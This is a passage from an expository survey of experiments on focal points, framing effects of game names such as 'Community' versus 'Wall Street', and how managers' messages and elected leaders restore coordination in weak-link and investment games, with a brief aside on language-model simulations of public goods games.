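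Learning how to play from the first set of games doesn't seem to explain the results. Ockenfels and Schier gave no feedback to limit such learning, and they found that people who had played stag hunts were no better than the others at predicting behaviour in one. The earlier game also seems to have affected more than beliefs. Second players in the trust game decide what to do if the first player trusts them, so they don't have to guess what the first player will do. Yet 61 percent of them shared after thinking about stag hunts, compared with 37 percent after trust games.

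Everyone in these studies started with one of the two games, so we can't tell from the results whether stag hunts made people more cooperative or trust games made them less so. Given what happened in Montpellier, the second is a real possibility.

### Small differences in what the players want

In Schelling's coin puzzle, most players chose heads even when tails paid them more. But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players with conflicting interests often fail to follow a focal point. In one game, players imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers. A conspicuous label often helped them meet when both earned the same amount at either building, but it was much less effective when their payoffs differed even minutely, and they often failed to meet.

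Crawford and colleagues suggest that players in such games reason step by step, much like the level-0 and level-1 players in Bacharach and Stahl's model. Their version assumes that the simplest players lean toward whatever pays them more. Suppose heads pays player A $5.10 and player B $5.00, while tails pays the reverse. A expects B to lean toward tails, say with probability 0.55. Tails is then worth $2.75 to her on average and heads about $2.30, so she chooses tails. B reasons the same way and chooses heads, so they fail to match and get nothing.

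A larger difference leads to the opposite mistake. With payoffs of $3 and $2 and the same expectation, heads is worth $1.35 to A and tails $1.10, so she chooses heads while B chooses tails. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that the pattern of failures changes with the size of the payoff difference.

*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found that players with equal payoffs followed the label more often when more money was at stake. Players with unequal payoffs did no better with more money, and matched about as often as the step-by-step model predicts.

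Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, made labels more conspicuous in several games with conflicting interests. This improved coordination when the degree of conflict was the same in every coordinated outcome. Penczynski, Sitzia and Zheng (2020) describe such a game, in which two concertgoers mainly want to go out together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. More conspicuous labels didn't help in games where the coordinated outcomes differed in both inequality and total payoff.

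An ordinary stag hunt avoids the difficulty because both hunters prefer the same equilibrium, but members of many real groups prefer different ones. When two merged firms have to adopt one accounting system, for example, both gain from a common choice, but each would rather keep its own. A leader who announces one of the systems may then have the same problem as the skyscraper labels.

### Team reasoning or guesses about guesses

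People coordinate on labels when their interests agree, but it is hard to tell how they do it. Team reasoning can explain why players of Hi-Lo choose Hi, but so can the assumption that each player expects her partner to choose at random and therefore picks the option with the higher payoff. Nicholas Bardsley and Aljaž Ule point out in *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) that this second, less exotic explanation could account for much of the evidence that seems to favour team reasoning. To test between the two explanations, experimenters need games in which they predict different choices.

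*Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes experiments in which Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) built coordination games from lists of cities. One list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Some participants guessed which city another person had picked freely, and others tried to choose the same city as a partner. Someone who reasons step by step should choose the city she thinks people would pick anyway, so her choice should resemble the guesses. A team reasoner could instead use the rule "take the odd one out", which leads to Mannheim, the only city on the list that is not a capital.

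In the Netherlands, only 17 percent guessed Mannheim, but 44 percent chose it when trying to match, which looks like team reasoning. In England, with a list of Calais and four capitals, 51 percent guessed Paris and 61 percent chose it when trying to match, as step-by-step reasoning predicts. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues were impressed that each group had mostly settled on one way of thinking, which suggested to them that people can sense which method the situation calls for.

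Gneezy and Rottenstreich were more skeptical. They gave students in San Diego sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and paid $5 for a match. Each student shuffled the cards showing the options, so nobody could match by choosing the first one listed. Besides the guessing and matching tasks, there was a third in which students earned the $5 if both chose the item that another person had judged to be different from the rest. The table gives the share who chose the Chinese city in each task.

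| Options | Guess what another person picked | Try to match | Find the different item |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |

Most students used the rule and chose Tianjin when all the options were fairly obscure, but they stopped using it when the two presidents were famous. Students choosing among Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin would have matched about 34 percent of the time, about the same as random choice. If they had looked for the different item, they would have matched about 65 percent of the time. They could find Tianjin when the task called for it, but with famous names they tended to guess what others would pick.

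Team reasoning also has trouble explaining Bodoff's results. A team that could earn 10 each by choosing Green would have no reason to settle for 5 on Blue, however well "Blue" described a picture. The experiment on stakes suggests that how people reason depends on the game, since its results fitted the step-by-step model only when the players' payoffs were unequal.

On this evidence, people can reason as a team but often don't, which leaves a possible role for a leader. The San Diego students who had to look for the different item needed only to learn what they were looking for, and a leader could tell them by naming the rule. But a list of cities has no safe option, so a player loses nothing by trying a rule that others ignore. In a stag hunt, a player who reasons as a team member gets 5 instead of 8 if the other player doesn't. Success with presidents and cities is therefore only indirect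 evidence about what people do in a stag hunt.

### An experimenter's sentence and a leader's

An experimenter is in some ways better placed than a leader to change how people see a game. Everyone gets her description of the game in the same words, before anything has gone wrong, and she has no visible stake in whether students choose stag or hare. A manager who calls a project "our joint venture" wants more effort from everyone who hears it. The listeners know this, so they have Aumann's reason to discount the message.

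Students may, however, read more into an experimenter's sentence than it says. In Montpellier, a student who saw an unexplained remark about the environment could reasonably have taken it as a hint about what the experimenter expected, and assumed that her partner would do the same. If so, the label worked partly through the authority of the person who wrote it, which is closer to leadership than it appears from the design. Testing this would require keeping the words the same while varying who they appear to come from.

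Unlike a fixed sentence, a leader can also choose words that fit what her followers see around them, which mattered a great deal in Bodoff's games, and answer the doubts that her first attempt raises. Ockenfels and Schier's results suggest that she could also choose what the group works on first. A team that starts with a task in which its members' interests agree may approach a risky joint project with more confidence, whatever the project is called.

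Both labels and descriptions are less likely to secure coordination in larger groups. Most of these experiments involved two people, and even with the most successful stag label in Montpellier's single round, only 71 percent of players hunted stag. At that rate, if a hunt needed all 16 members of a group, each hunter would have less than a 1 percent chance that all the others would turn up.

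## Whether a game's name changes beliefs or preferences

In a social dilemma, unlike in a stag hunt, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even if she expects the others to. Yet in several experiments people cooperated more when a social dilemma had a friendly name, and researchers disagree about why. The name may change what people want, for example by making them ashamed to defect. Or many people may already be willing to cooperate if the others do, and the name may change only what they expect the others to do.

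How a leader can use a name depends on whether it changes beliefs or preferences. If it changes what people expect others to do, she has to reach the whole group at once and be believed, and a few disappointments could undo the effect. If it changes what people want, she can persuade them one at a time, whatever they expect others to do.

### How a social dilemma can become a stag hunt

In Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, two partners get 7 each for working hard and 6 each for slacking, and a lone slacker gets 8 to the other's 5. Suppose that a partner who slacks while the other works hard feels guilty, and that the guilt is as bad for her as losing *g* units. If the other works hard with probability *p*, her expected payoffs are:

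- working hard: 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 2*p*
- slacking: (8 − *g*)*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + (2 − *g*)*p*

The two are equal when *gp* = 1, so her break-even probability is 1/*g*. If *g* is below 1, she slacks however much she trusts her partner. If *g* is 2, she does better by working hard when her partner is more than 50 percent likely to work hard. Economists call such a person a conditional cooperator. Two conditional cooperators are playing a stag hunt, although the monetary payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

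A conditional cooperator with a *g* of 2 who thinks her partner is 40 percent likely to work hard will slack. A new name for the project could lead her to work hard by raising *p* above 50 percent or *g* above 2.5. Observers couldn't tell which from her choice alone.

### Community and Wall Street

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment on names in 2004. American college students, and in a second study Israeli pilots, played a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds. The researchers called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others, and changed nothing else. Players cooperated far more in the Community Game, from the first round on. People who had predicted the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A player's reputation for cooperating did not help to predict who would cooperate.

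Later researchers have mostly found smaller differences, and some have found none. The table shows some of the earlier results collected in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023). Some of the experiments used a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and is split equally among everyone, but each member would earn more by keeping her own money.

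| Year | Names compared | Game | Extra cooperation under the friendlier name (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Community, Wall Street | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | +34.6 |
| 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods, 1 round | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Community, Stock Market | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | Public goods, 1 round | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Community, Banker | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | −8.9 |
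| 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | Prisoner's dilemma, 1 round | +10.7 |

The largest difference comes from one of the smallest experiments, with 48 players. The 2012 experiment, with 448 participants, is probably a better guide to how a name can affect play in a prisoner's dilemma.

All of these experiments compared a friendly name with a less friendly one. None of the earlier experiments that Bernold and colleagues list found a statistically significant difference between a friendly name and no name. Engel and Rand (2014), for example, found none between a cooperative and a neutral description of a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, praising the stag had little effect on players in the Montpellier stag hunt, while praising the hare had a large effect. An unfriendly name may reduce cooperation more than a friendly one increases it.

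### Taking away the guesswork

The 2012 experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues is also the most informative about how a game's name affects behavior. They first confirmed that people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". They then changed the rules in two ways, and each time the effect of the name disappeared.

In one variation, only one player in each pair chose her own action. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have had the same effect on her as on anyone else. But it could not help her guess her partner's choice, because her partner did not make one.

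In the other variation, the players moved one after the other, so the second player knew what the first had done. The first player still had to predict the second's response, but that is easier than guessing a simultaneous choice. If both are conditional cooperators with a *g* of 2, the second player works hard if the first did (getting 7 rather than 6) and slacks if the first slacked (getting 6 rather than 5). A first player who knows this works hard, because she gets 7 by working hard and 6 by slacking. When the same two people choose simultaneously, there are two equilibria, and the game's name can influence which one they reach.

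Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that a game's name affects players' beliefs rather than their preferences, and that it helps them coordinate. If so, a name helps conditional cooperators in the same way a focal point helps Schelling's coin players, by shaping what each player expects the others to do.

The experiment leaves some room for doubt, because a player may want to cooperate only with someone who chose to cooperate with her, and a partner who controls nothing can't make that choice. The name could have stopped having an effect because the player's motives had changed, not because she no longer had to guess what her partner would do. The results from players who moved in turn are harder to explain this way, since both players had a real choice.

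A simpler test is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The dictator doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used the game in *Do People Care about Social Context?* to look for an effect on preferences alone. They found that superficial labels didn't affect dictators' choices. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) compared describing a choice as giving with describing it as taking in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect on dictators.

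However, *The power of moral words* (2019) reports that morally loaded words changed people's choices in an "extreme" dictator game. Unlike a name such as "Community Game", which describes the occasion, these words express a judgement of the act itself. People may well be more reluctant to do something once it has an ugly name, whatever they expect of others.

### What others expect of you

Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt argued that beliefs and preferences are not always separate. Their example in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (2006) is a dictator with $1,000 to divide who feels guilty if she gives less than the recipient expects. If the experimenter calls the game "let's split a grand", she may assume that the recipient expects half, and give it. If he calls it "the German tipping game", she may give some small change without feeling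 guilty. The recipient has no choice to make in either game, and the name changes only what the dictator thinks the recipient expects, not how much she dislikes disappointing people.

The same motive can turn a public goods game into a coordination game. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' version, three players each start with 20 "Taler". The experimenter multiplies whatever they put into the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a player gets back half of each Taler she contributes. Suppose she feels guilt worth 0.6 Taler for each Taler she gives below what she thinks the others expect. Giving one Taler less than they expect then saves her 0.5 Taler but adds guilt worth 0.6, so she gives exactly what she thinks they expect.

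If all three feel this way, any contribution they all expect of one another is an equilibrium. Each gives what they expect the others to give, so they finish with 20 Taler each if they all expect nothing and 30 each if they all expect everything. This puts them in much the same position as the players in the weak-link game.

Dufwenberg and colleagues ran this game once with 255 people in Bonn. The instructions referred to "the experiment" for some players and "the community experiment" for others. The researchers also varied whether people gave Taler to the pot or took Taler out of it. After deciding, players guessed how much the others had contributed and what the others had guessed, and could win €20 for each exact answer.

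The word "community" reduced contributions. It also lowered people's estimates of what others expected of them, and probably their estimates of what others gave, which fits the view that a game's name affects behavior through beliefs. The only explanation Dufwenberg and colleagues offered for the drop was that people in different places may associate different things with the same word. Among those who gave anything, people who thought the others expected more also gave more. But between 28 and 32 percent of players gave nothing even though they thought the others expected something, so guilt doesn't motivate everyone.

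People stated their beliefs after contributing, so some who had given little may have reported low expectations to justify it, which weakens the evidence a little. The more worrying result for a leader is that the friendly word "community" had the opposite of its usual effect, so she can't assume her listeners will understand it as she does.

### What happens when people play again

If a name only changes expectations, experience should eventually correct them. In *Framing and repeated competition*, Masiliūnas and Nax (2020) tested this with games in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1,000, with higher numbers being more competitive. Some players read abstract instructions about "actions" and "other participants". Others read instructions worded in terms of business or competition, which in two of the games cast them as a "manager" deciding how many products to sell.

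Masiliūnas and Nax designed two of their games so that beliefs and preferences would have different effects. In both, a selfish player who expects her opponent to choose 250 should also choose 250. If she expects 400, her best choice rises to about 288 in the first game but falls to about 213 in the second. A name that made people want to beat their opponents would therefore raise their numbers in both games, while a name that only made them expect higher numbers from their opponents would raise their own in the first game and lower them in the second.

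Business language raised the average number by 60 percent in the first game and by 6 percent in the second, where the increase was too small to distinguish from no effect. Masiliūnas and Nax concluded that the wording affected choices mostly by changing players' beliefs, and that a smaller effect on preferences offset the effect of beliefs in the second game. The influence of the wording declined over the rounds as players saw what their opponents did. The stag hunt resembles the first game in that a player's best choice moves in the same direction as her opponent's choice.

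Bernold and colleagues found the opposite pattern over time. They had 188 people in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four, under the name "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game". Players had 20 points per round and got back 0.4 points for each point they contributed. They played ten rounds, with new partners each time, and before each round they said how much they expected the others to contribute.

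| Name | Contribution, round 1 | Expected from others, round 1 | Contribution, average of 10 rounds | Expected from others, average of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Game | 11.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Environment Game | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Game | 10.4 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street Game | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Players of the two games started with similar contributions and expectations. By the tenth round, those in the Wall Street Game were giving 4.6 points, less than half their initial contribution, while contributions in the Community Game had fallen much less. So the name's effect didn't come from different initial expectations.

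The game's name doesn't seem to have changed players' preferences either, at least as Bernold and colleagues measured them. Before the ten rounds, each player stated how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the others, which shows how willing she is to cooperate without her having to guess what they will give. Under every name, between 60 and 77 percent of players were conditional cooperators. The Wall Street players were slightly more generous on this measure than the Community players, although they later gave much less.

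Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged people who already cared about others to act on that concern. They had measured it beforehand through a series of choices about dividing money with a stranger. In the Community Game, the more generous half of the players gave 76 percent of their points in the first round and still gave 67 percent in the tenth. The more selfish half gave less and less under every name. The explanation is plausible, but each name was used in only two sessions, and the players in a session kept meeting one another, so one unusually cooperative session could have produced much of the difference.

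The number of equilibria may help explain why the two sets of results differ. The games that Masiliūnas and Nax used have a single equilibrium for selfish players, so experience moves everyone toward it, whatever the wording. A social dilemma among conditional cooperators can have several equilibria, and experience can then strengthen the effect of a name. Suppose the partners' break-even probability is 50 percent, and that 55 percent of people work hard under one name and 45 percent under another. People who learn these rates have a reason to work hard under the first name and to slack under the second, so the gap will grow. Some labels in the Montpellier stag hunt likewise kept their influence over 20 rounds.

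### Seeing a different game

A name may also change behavior through something other than beliefs or preferences. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, argue that it changes how much conflict people see between their interests and their partner's. Someone who hears "stock exchange" may think of the other player as a rival, even with the payoffs in front of her. She then cooperates less, although her general concern for others and her estimate of what her partner will do are the same. This is close to how frames work in Gibbons and colleagues' model.

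In two studies with 1,615 people in total, Columbus and colleagues asked players of a named prisoner's dilemma how they saw the situation and what they expected of their partner. Perceived conflict of interest statistically accounted for the name's effect on cooperation, but players' beliefs and preferences did not. Cooperation also changed when the researchers changed the perceived conflict separately from the name. This is better evidence of causation than the statistical analysis alone, though the researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory.

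The effect of the name itself was less reliable. It appeared in the first study, where people could only cooperate or defect, but not in the second, where they could cooperate to any degree. Columbus and colleagues therefore doubted how far such effects generalise.

Researchers have also varied stories and wording in experiments on language models instead of people. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) gave copies of one model a "bedtime story" before they played a public goods game. Copies that all had the same story about teamwork contributed more than copies with a nonsense story. When stories or instructions were assigned at random within a group, the copies told to maximise their own reward earned the most. Großmann and colleagues suspect that the effect reflects statistical patterns in the training text and do not regard it as human-like priming. Results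 also differ greatly between models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had several models play a public goods game in which groups could also reward and punish. One model contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and another only 5.4. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which varied the description of a prisoner's dilemma, warns against basing scientific claims on such simulations without checking how much the results depend on such details as wording.

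### Naming the leader

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which one group member contributed first and the others saw that contribution before they decided. The game was called either "Wall Street" or "Community", and its players were called either "leaders" and "followers" or "first movers" and "second movers". People contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street". The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. The researchers concluded that names affect beliefs and not preferences.

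The published version, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), reached a different conclusion. In both of its studies, contributions were lowest when the game had the Community name and the person who went first was called a "first mover". Beliefs still predicted contributions well, but this time the names had an effect even after the researchers controlled for beliefs.

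To control for beliefs, researchers in effect compare people who reported the same expectations and check whether the name still makes a difference. If the reports are imprecise, some of the influence of beliefs will be attributed to something else. If people adjust their reports to fit what they have already done, the comparison will overstate the influence of beliefs. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided both problems by changing the rules of the game instead of asking people what they believed, which is a good reason to give their result more weight.

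Cartwright and Drouvelis also found that the drop in contributions came mainly from the people who went first. Those who followed then gave less as well. They may have been responding to the name or copying the first person.

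## Laboratory tests of what leaders say to a group stuck in coordination failure

In most of the experiments on labels and names, the researchers wrote the words, and participants read them before they had any history with one another. A leader who takes over a failing group has a harder job, because its members have already learned not to rely on each other. To recreate this situation in the laboratory, Brandts and Cooper let groups fail, then put a manager in charge of each one. In some groups, the manager could write to the employees.

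### The turnaround game

Each experimental "firm" has four employees and a manager. In every round, each employee privately decides how many of her 40 weekly working hours to spend on "Task A", which stands for effort. She can choose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. As in any weak-link game, the firm's success depends on the lowest effort anyone chose. The payoffs, in points, are:

- employee: 200 − 5 × own effort + *B* × lowest effort
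- manager: 100 + (60 − 4*B*) × lowest effort

The manager can set the bonus, *B*, at any whole number from 6 to 15. Everyone gains if all the employees work harder, but the bonus comes out of the manager's share. If all four employees work 40 hours at a bonus of 6, each earns 240 points and the manager earns 1,540. At a bonus of 14, each employee earns 560 and the manager earns 260.

Suppose all four employees have been choosing zero hours, which pays each of them 200 points. An employee who moves up to 10 hours gives up 50 points for certain. At a bonus of 6, she gets 60 back if the other three also move up and nothing if any of them stays at zero, so she ends up with either 210 or 150. She breaks even on average if there is a 5/6 chance that all three move up. If they decide independently, each must be about 94 percent likely to do so. At a bonus of 14, she ends up with either 290 or 150,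 and the chance she needs falls to 5/14. Each of the others must still be about 71 percent likely to move up, which is a lot to expect of people who have all been choosing zero.

If the others either all join in or stay at zero, the probability of their joining in at which an employee breaks even is 5/*B*, whether the move is to 10 hours or to 40. Going straight to 40 therefore takes no more confidence than moving to 10, although an employee who does so alone loses 200 points instead of 50.

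Employees see only the lowest effort in the firm, so someone who works 40 hours while a colleague does nothing can't lead by example. Brandts and Cooper designed the game this way partly to make the manager the main possible leader.

For the first ten rounds, the bonus stayed at 6 and the manager only watched. The average lowest effort fell from 7.1 hours to 2.4, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the 86 firms. All participants had read instructions about firms, managers and employees, so a corporate setting alone did not get them to work together.

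### What messages added

The managers then ran their firms for 20 rounds. Some could only set the bonus. Others could also send a message, which all four employees saw along with the bonus before choosing their hours. In a third version, employees could write back to the manager but not to one another. The messages were not binding. The table shows the average minimum effort over the 20 rounds in the 2005 version of the study, with the number of firms in brackets.

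| | Cleveland | Barcelona | Both cities | Average bonus | Manager's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.1 (10) | 3.5 (18) | 4.2 (28) | 9.3 | 183 |
| Manager writes | 15.4 (20) | 4.9 (7) | 12.7 (27) | 9.3 | 376 |
| Manager and employees write | 28.0 (6) | 16.9 (15) | 20.1 (21) | 9.9 | 446 |

Effort was higher with messages, although managers paid about the same bonuses. The combined figures for the two cities understate the benefit of letting employees reply, because most of the firms in which only the manager wrote were in Cleveland, where firms did better. After controlling for city and each firm's effort in the tenth round, Brandts and Cooper found that the manager's messages had a fairly weak effect and the employees' replies had a strong additional one.

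Having a person in charge made little difference without messages. In ten more firms, a computer raised the bonus to 10 and kept it there. Their average lowest effort was 11.8 hours, but by chance they had started from a better position. Among firms that had fallen to zero, a computer did about as well as a silent human.

The replies may have helped because employees told managers what to do. One manager made vague promises of higher bonuses, without success. An employee suggested naming specific steps, such as a bonus of 11 if everyone worked 30 hours and 12 if everyone worked 40. The manager partly followed the advice, and after several similar messages all four employees were working 40 hours. Another employee wrote "Send us some messages" to a manager who had only set the bonus.

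Managers also wrote more when employees could reply. They asked for a specific number of hours in 36 percent of rounds, compared with 14 percent when only managers could write. But they told the group what an employee had written in only about 3 percent of rounds, so employees seldom learned of a colleague's promise to work hard.

### What successful managers wrote

Two research assistants independently sorted the messages by content, and one message could fall into several categories. Brandts and Cooper estimated how each kind of message affected the lowest effort and the manager's profit in the same round, controlling for the firm's effort in the previous two rounds. In the table, profit is relative to the average, and an asterisk marks an effect on effort that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

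| What the manager did | Share of rounds | Change in profit, all rounds | Change in profit, after a round at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more effort | 35% | +33%* | +28%* |
| Drew attention to the bonus | 17% | +34%* | +25%* |
| Praised or thanked | 13% | +9% | −13% |
| Pointed out the gains from higher effort | 11% | +19%* | +4% |
| Laid out a long-term plan | 10% | −16% | +36% |
| Criticised | 10% | −6% | −18%* |
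| Offered a deal, such as more pay next round for more effort now | 8% | +7% | +3% |
| Raised the bonus by 1 | | −7%* | +6%* |

The most effective messages were simple. Managers asked for high effort, said that everyone would gain from it and implied that the pay was good. Brandts and Cooper recommend the same combination in the abstract of their published article (2007).

Among the 39 firms that could use messages and had started at zero, the more profitable and less profitable ones paid nearly the same average bonuses in the first five rounds (8.9 and 8.7). But managers of the more profitable firms asked for a specific number of hours in 34 percent of those rounds, compared with 9 percent for managers of the less profitable firms. They also drew attention to the bonus more often, in 26 percent of rounds compared with 1 percent.

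Raising the bonus increased effort, but usually by too little to cover the cost to the manager. At 40 hours, each extra point of bonus costs the manager 160 points. Communication is more profitable than bonuses partly because it costs the manager nothing.

Promises of later bonuses had little effect in the round when managers made them. Employees had reason to doubt them, since breaking a promise to raise the bonus from 9 to 12 would save the manager 480 points at full effort. Even a reliable promise was worth nothing to an employee if one colleague stayed at zero effort. Firms whose managers offered deals had somewhat higher effort a round later. Because most of the deals were short-term, Brandts and Cooper attribute this to a relationship starting to form.

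Long-term plans seem to have worked in failing firms and backfired in successful ones, although both estimates are uncertain. In a failing firm, a plan was usually a schedule for raising effort and bonuses together. Once effort was high, a plan was more often an attempt by the manager to keep more of the money.

Managers mentioned fairness, trust and reciprocity in less than 1 percent of rounds each. Brandts and Cooper were surprised, and suggest that such ideas may be so familiar that people don't bother to state them. After effort rose from 20 hours to 30, one manager wrote, "Thanks. I appreciate it. Now I'll raise it to 11." The manager was presenting the higher bonus as a reward without using the word.

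These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison between firms with and without messages, because managers chose what to write. A manager who asked for 40 hours may also have been clearer or more persistent in ways that the categories didn't capture. The two assistants also agreed only moderately on how to classify the messages.

### Cleveland and Barcelona

Firms in Barcelona did only slightly worse than those in Cleveland when managers couldn't write messages, but much worse when they could. Weaker incentives can't explain the difference, since 500 points paid one euro in Barcelona and one dollar in Cleveland, when a euro was worth about $1.15.

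Managers in Barcelona criticised their employees more often and praised them less often. Barcelona accounted for half of the rounds with messages, but for 71 percent of the rounds in which managers criticised their employees and only 38 percent of those in which they praised them. Some of the criticism was probably a reaction to poor results. After allowing for past effort, Brandts and Cooper found that Barcelona managers praised their employees less often and responded to their messages more often, but neither habit had a reliable effect on effort. Barcelona managers also drew attention to the bonus less often, which did affect effort, and Brandts and Cooper think this may be the most important difference.

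They also warn against treating the gap as a cultural difference, since the two groups of students differed in several ways. There were only seven Barcelona firms in which managers alone could write, so a few unusually poor managers could also have lowered the average a good deal.

### An instruction or a frame?

A message that says "everyone choose 40" need not change how anyone sees the game. The employees already have the payoff table and presumably know that 40 hours each would be best. They lack a reason to think the others will switch to 40 now, and a request that reaches all four gives them one. Brandts and Cooper describe a good manager as a coordination device, which fairly describes someone who makes one option a focal point.

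Pointing out the mutual gains is closer to framing, because it presents the work as a joint project and might prompt team reasoning. But it helped mainly the first time a manager did it, and had little effect in firms that had just had a round at zero. Requests for effort worked in both situations. This suggests that employees needed at most one reminder of their common interest, but needed a signal to act whenever they had little confidence in one another.

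The bonus finding is the best candidate for a framing effect. Employees could already see the bonus on their screens, so a manager who mentioned it added only an interpretation, usually that the pay was generous. Mentioning the bonus was associated with higher effort even after Brandts and Cooper controlled for its size. Employees may have come to see themselves as being treated well and owing something in return. But they may also have taken the remark as a hint that further increases would follow, in which case the message changed the payoffs they expected.

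The managers in Brandts and Cooper's experiment wrote their own messages, which mixed requests with framing. The evidence suggests that plain requests explain a good part of what the managers achieved, and that framing probably explains less. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to send every group the same request and vary only the framing around it.

### Leaders the group has elected

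In the 2007 article, 9 of the 27 groups whose manager could write to them were still at complete failure in the last five rounds, according to Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014) in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*. They wondered whether a leader would do better with more legitimacy, meaning that followers see the leader's position as proper and deserved.

In a lab at Florida State University, 59 groups of five employees played six rounds at a bonus of 6. By the sixth round, 55 groups were at zero. In some groups, a computer then picked a leader at random from the five employees. In others, the employees voted, knowing only how each person had scored on a trivia quiz and how much effort they had made so far. The leader could send a message to the whole group before each of the next 12 rounds, but otherwise played and earned like everyone else. The bonus either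 stayed at 6 or rose to 10.

Here the researchers controlled both who could write and how much employees earned, so they could compare the effects of the two directly. The table shows the average lowest effort in the last six rounds.

| | Bonus stays at 6 | Bonus rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0 | 5.2 |
| Leader chosen at random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected leader | 25.5 | 38.7 |

A leader picked at random raised effort by about 20 to 25 hours, while the higher bonus raised it by 5 to 13. This supports Brandts and Cooper's earlier conclusion without their complication about who pays for the bonus. Groups with elected leaders did better still, and all of those with the higher bonus spent a long stretch at 40 hours. The gain from electing a leader rather than picking one at random was smaller and less certain than the gain from having a leader at all.

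Brandts and colleagues tested three explanations for the advantage of elected leaders:

- Voters might have picked more able people. They did favour those with higher quiz scores and more past effort, but neither quality predicted success as a leader.
- Followers might have been readier to obey someone they had chosen. But a suggestion to choose 40 had about the same effect whoever made it.
- Elected leaders might have behaved differently. In the first three rounds after taking over, they wrote more messages that suggested 40 hours and explained why. When the researchers allowed for what leaders wrote in their first message, the advantage of elected leaders disappeared.

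The election therefore seems to have changed the leaders more than their followers. Brandts and colleagues suggest that elected leaders feel more responsible for their group's result. The election gave them a weak mandate, since 13 of the 20 winners received only two of the five votes, and their groups were not told the count. Followers might also be more willing to obey a leader who had strong support.

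Small differences in this experiment warrant some caution, because groups that happened to get the harder of two versions of the trivia quiz did much worse in the later rounds. Brandts and colleagues had no explanation for this.

The study also offers the best evidence that an instruction works better with a reason. Leaders who explained their suggestion mostly said that everyone would earn more. In the first three rounds, every leader who gave an explanation had suggested 40, so the researchers could compare requests with and without reasons. Both the suggestion and the explanation raised effort, by roughly similar amounts. A reason may have made the request more convincing, or it may have assured each employee that her colleagues now saw the point too. Leaders chose whether to explain, so better leaders may have been more likely to do so.

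### Advice that might be wrong

In the turnaround game, nobody doubts that the group would benefit if everyone worked 40 hours, but real leaders often ask people to commit to a project whose value only the leader can judge. In 2010, the chief executive of Palm, a struggling smartphone maker, sent employees an optimistic email about its future. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) uses this example to distinguish two beliefs that a leader needs to create. Employees had to believe that the company could recover, and also that their colleagues believed it. An employee convinced by the email still had reason to look for another job if she thought the others were doing so. The paper calls a leader's ability to create both beliefs "social credibility".

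In their experiment, five investors each have 7 points, which they can keep or put into a project. The project pays each person who invests the number of people who invest plus the project's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. If the quality is 3, for example, each gets 8 when all five invest, but someone who invests alone gets 4. At qualities of 3 and above, the investors face a stag hunt. At 2, they just break even if all five invest, and below that they lose points even if everyone invests.

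A sixth player, the advisor, receives an estimate of a project's quality that is right 80 percent of the time and then recommends "Invest" or "Don't Invest". The advisor earns 10 points if all five investors invest in a project of quality 1 or higher, or if none invests in a project of quality 0, and 2 points otherwise. The advisor therefore has an incentive to recommend projects of quality 1, which lose the investors money.

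The groups first played ten rounds without advice, and by the end only a quarter of the investors were still investing. Advisors then made recommendations for 20 rounds. When they recommended investing, all five investors did so about half the time.

More careful advisors tended to do better. Those who recommended investing only if they estimated a project's quality at 2 or higher were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median, at least in groups that had started with little investment. Aggressive advisors lost influence. After an advisor recommended investing in a project whose quality turned out to be 0 or 1, fewer people followed the same advice the next two times the advisor gave it, after which the effect began to fade.

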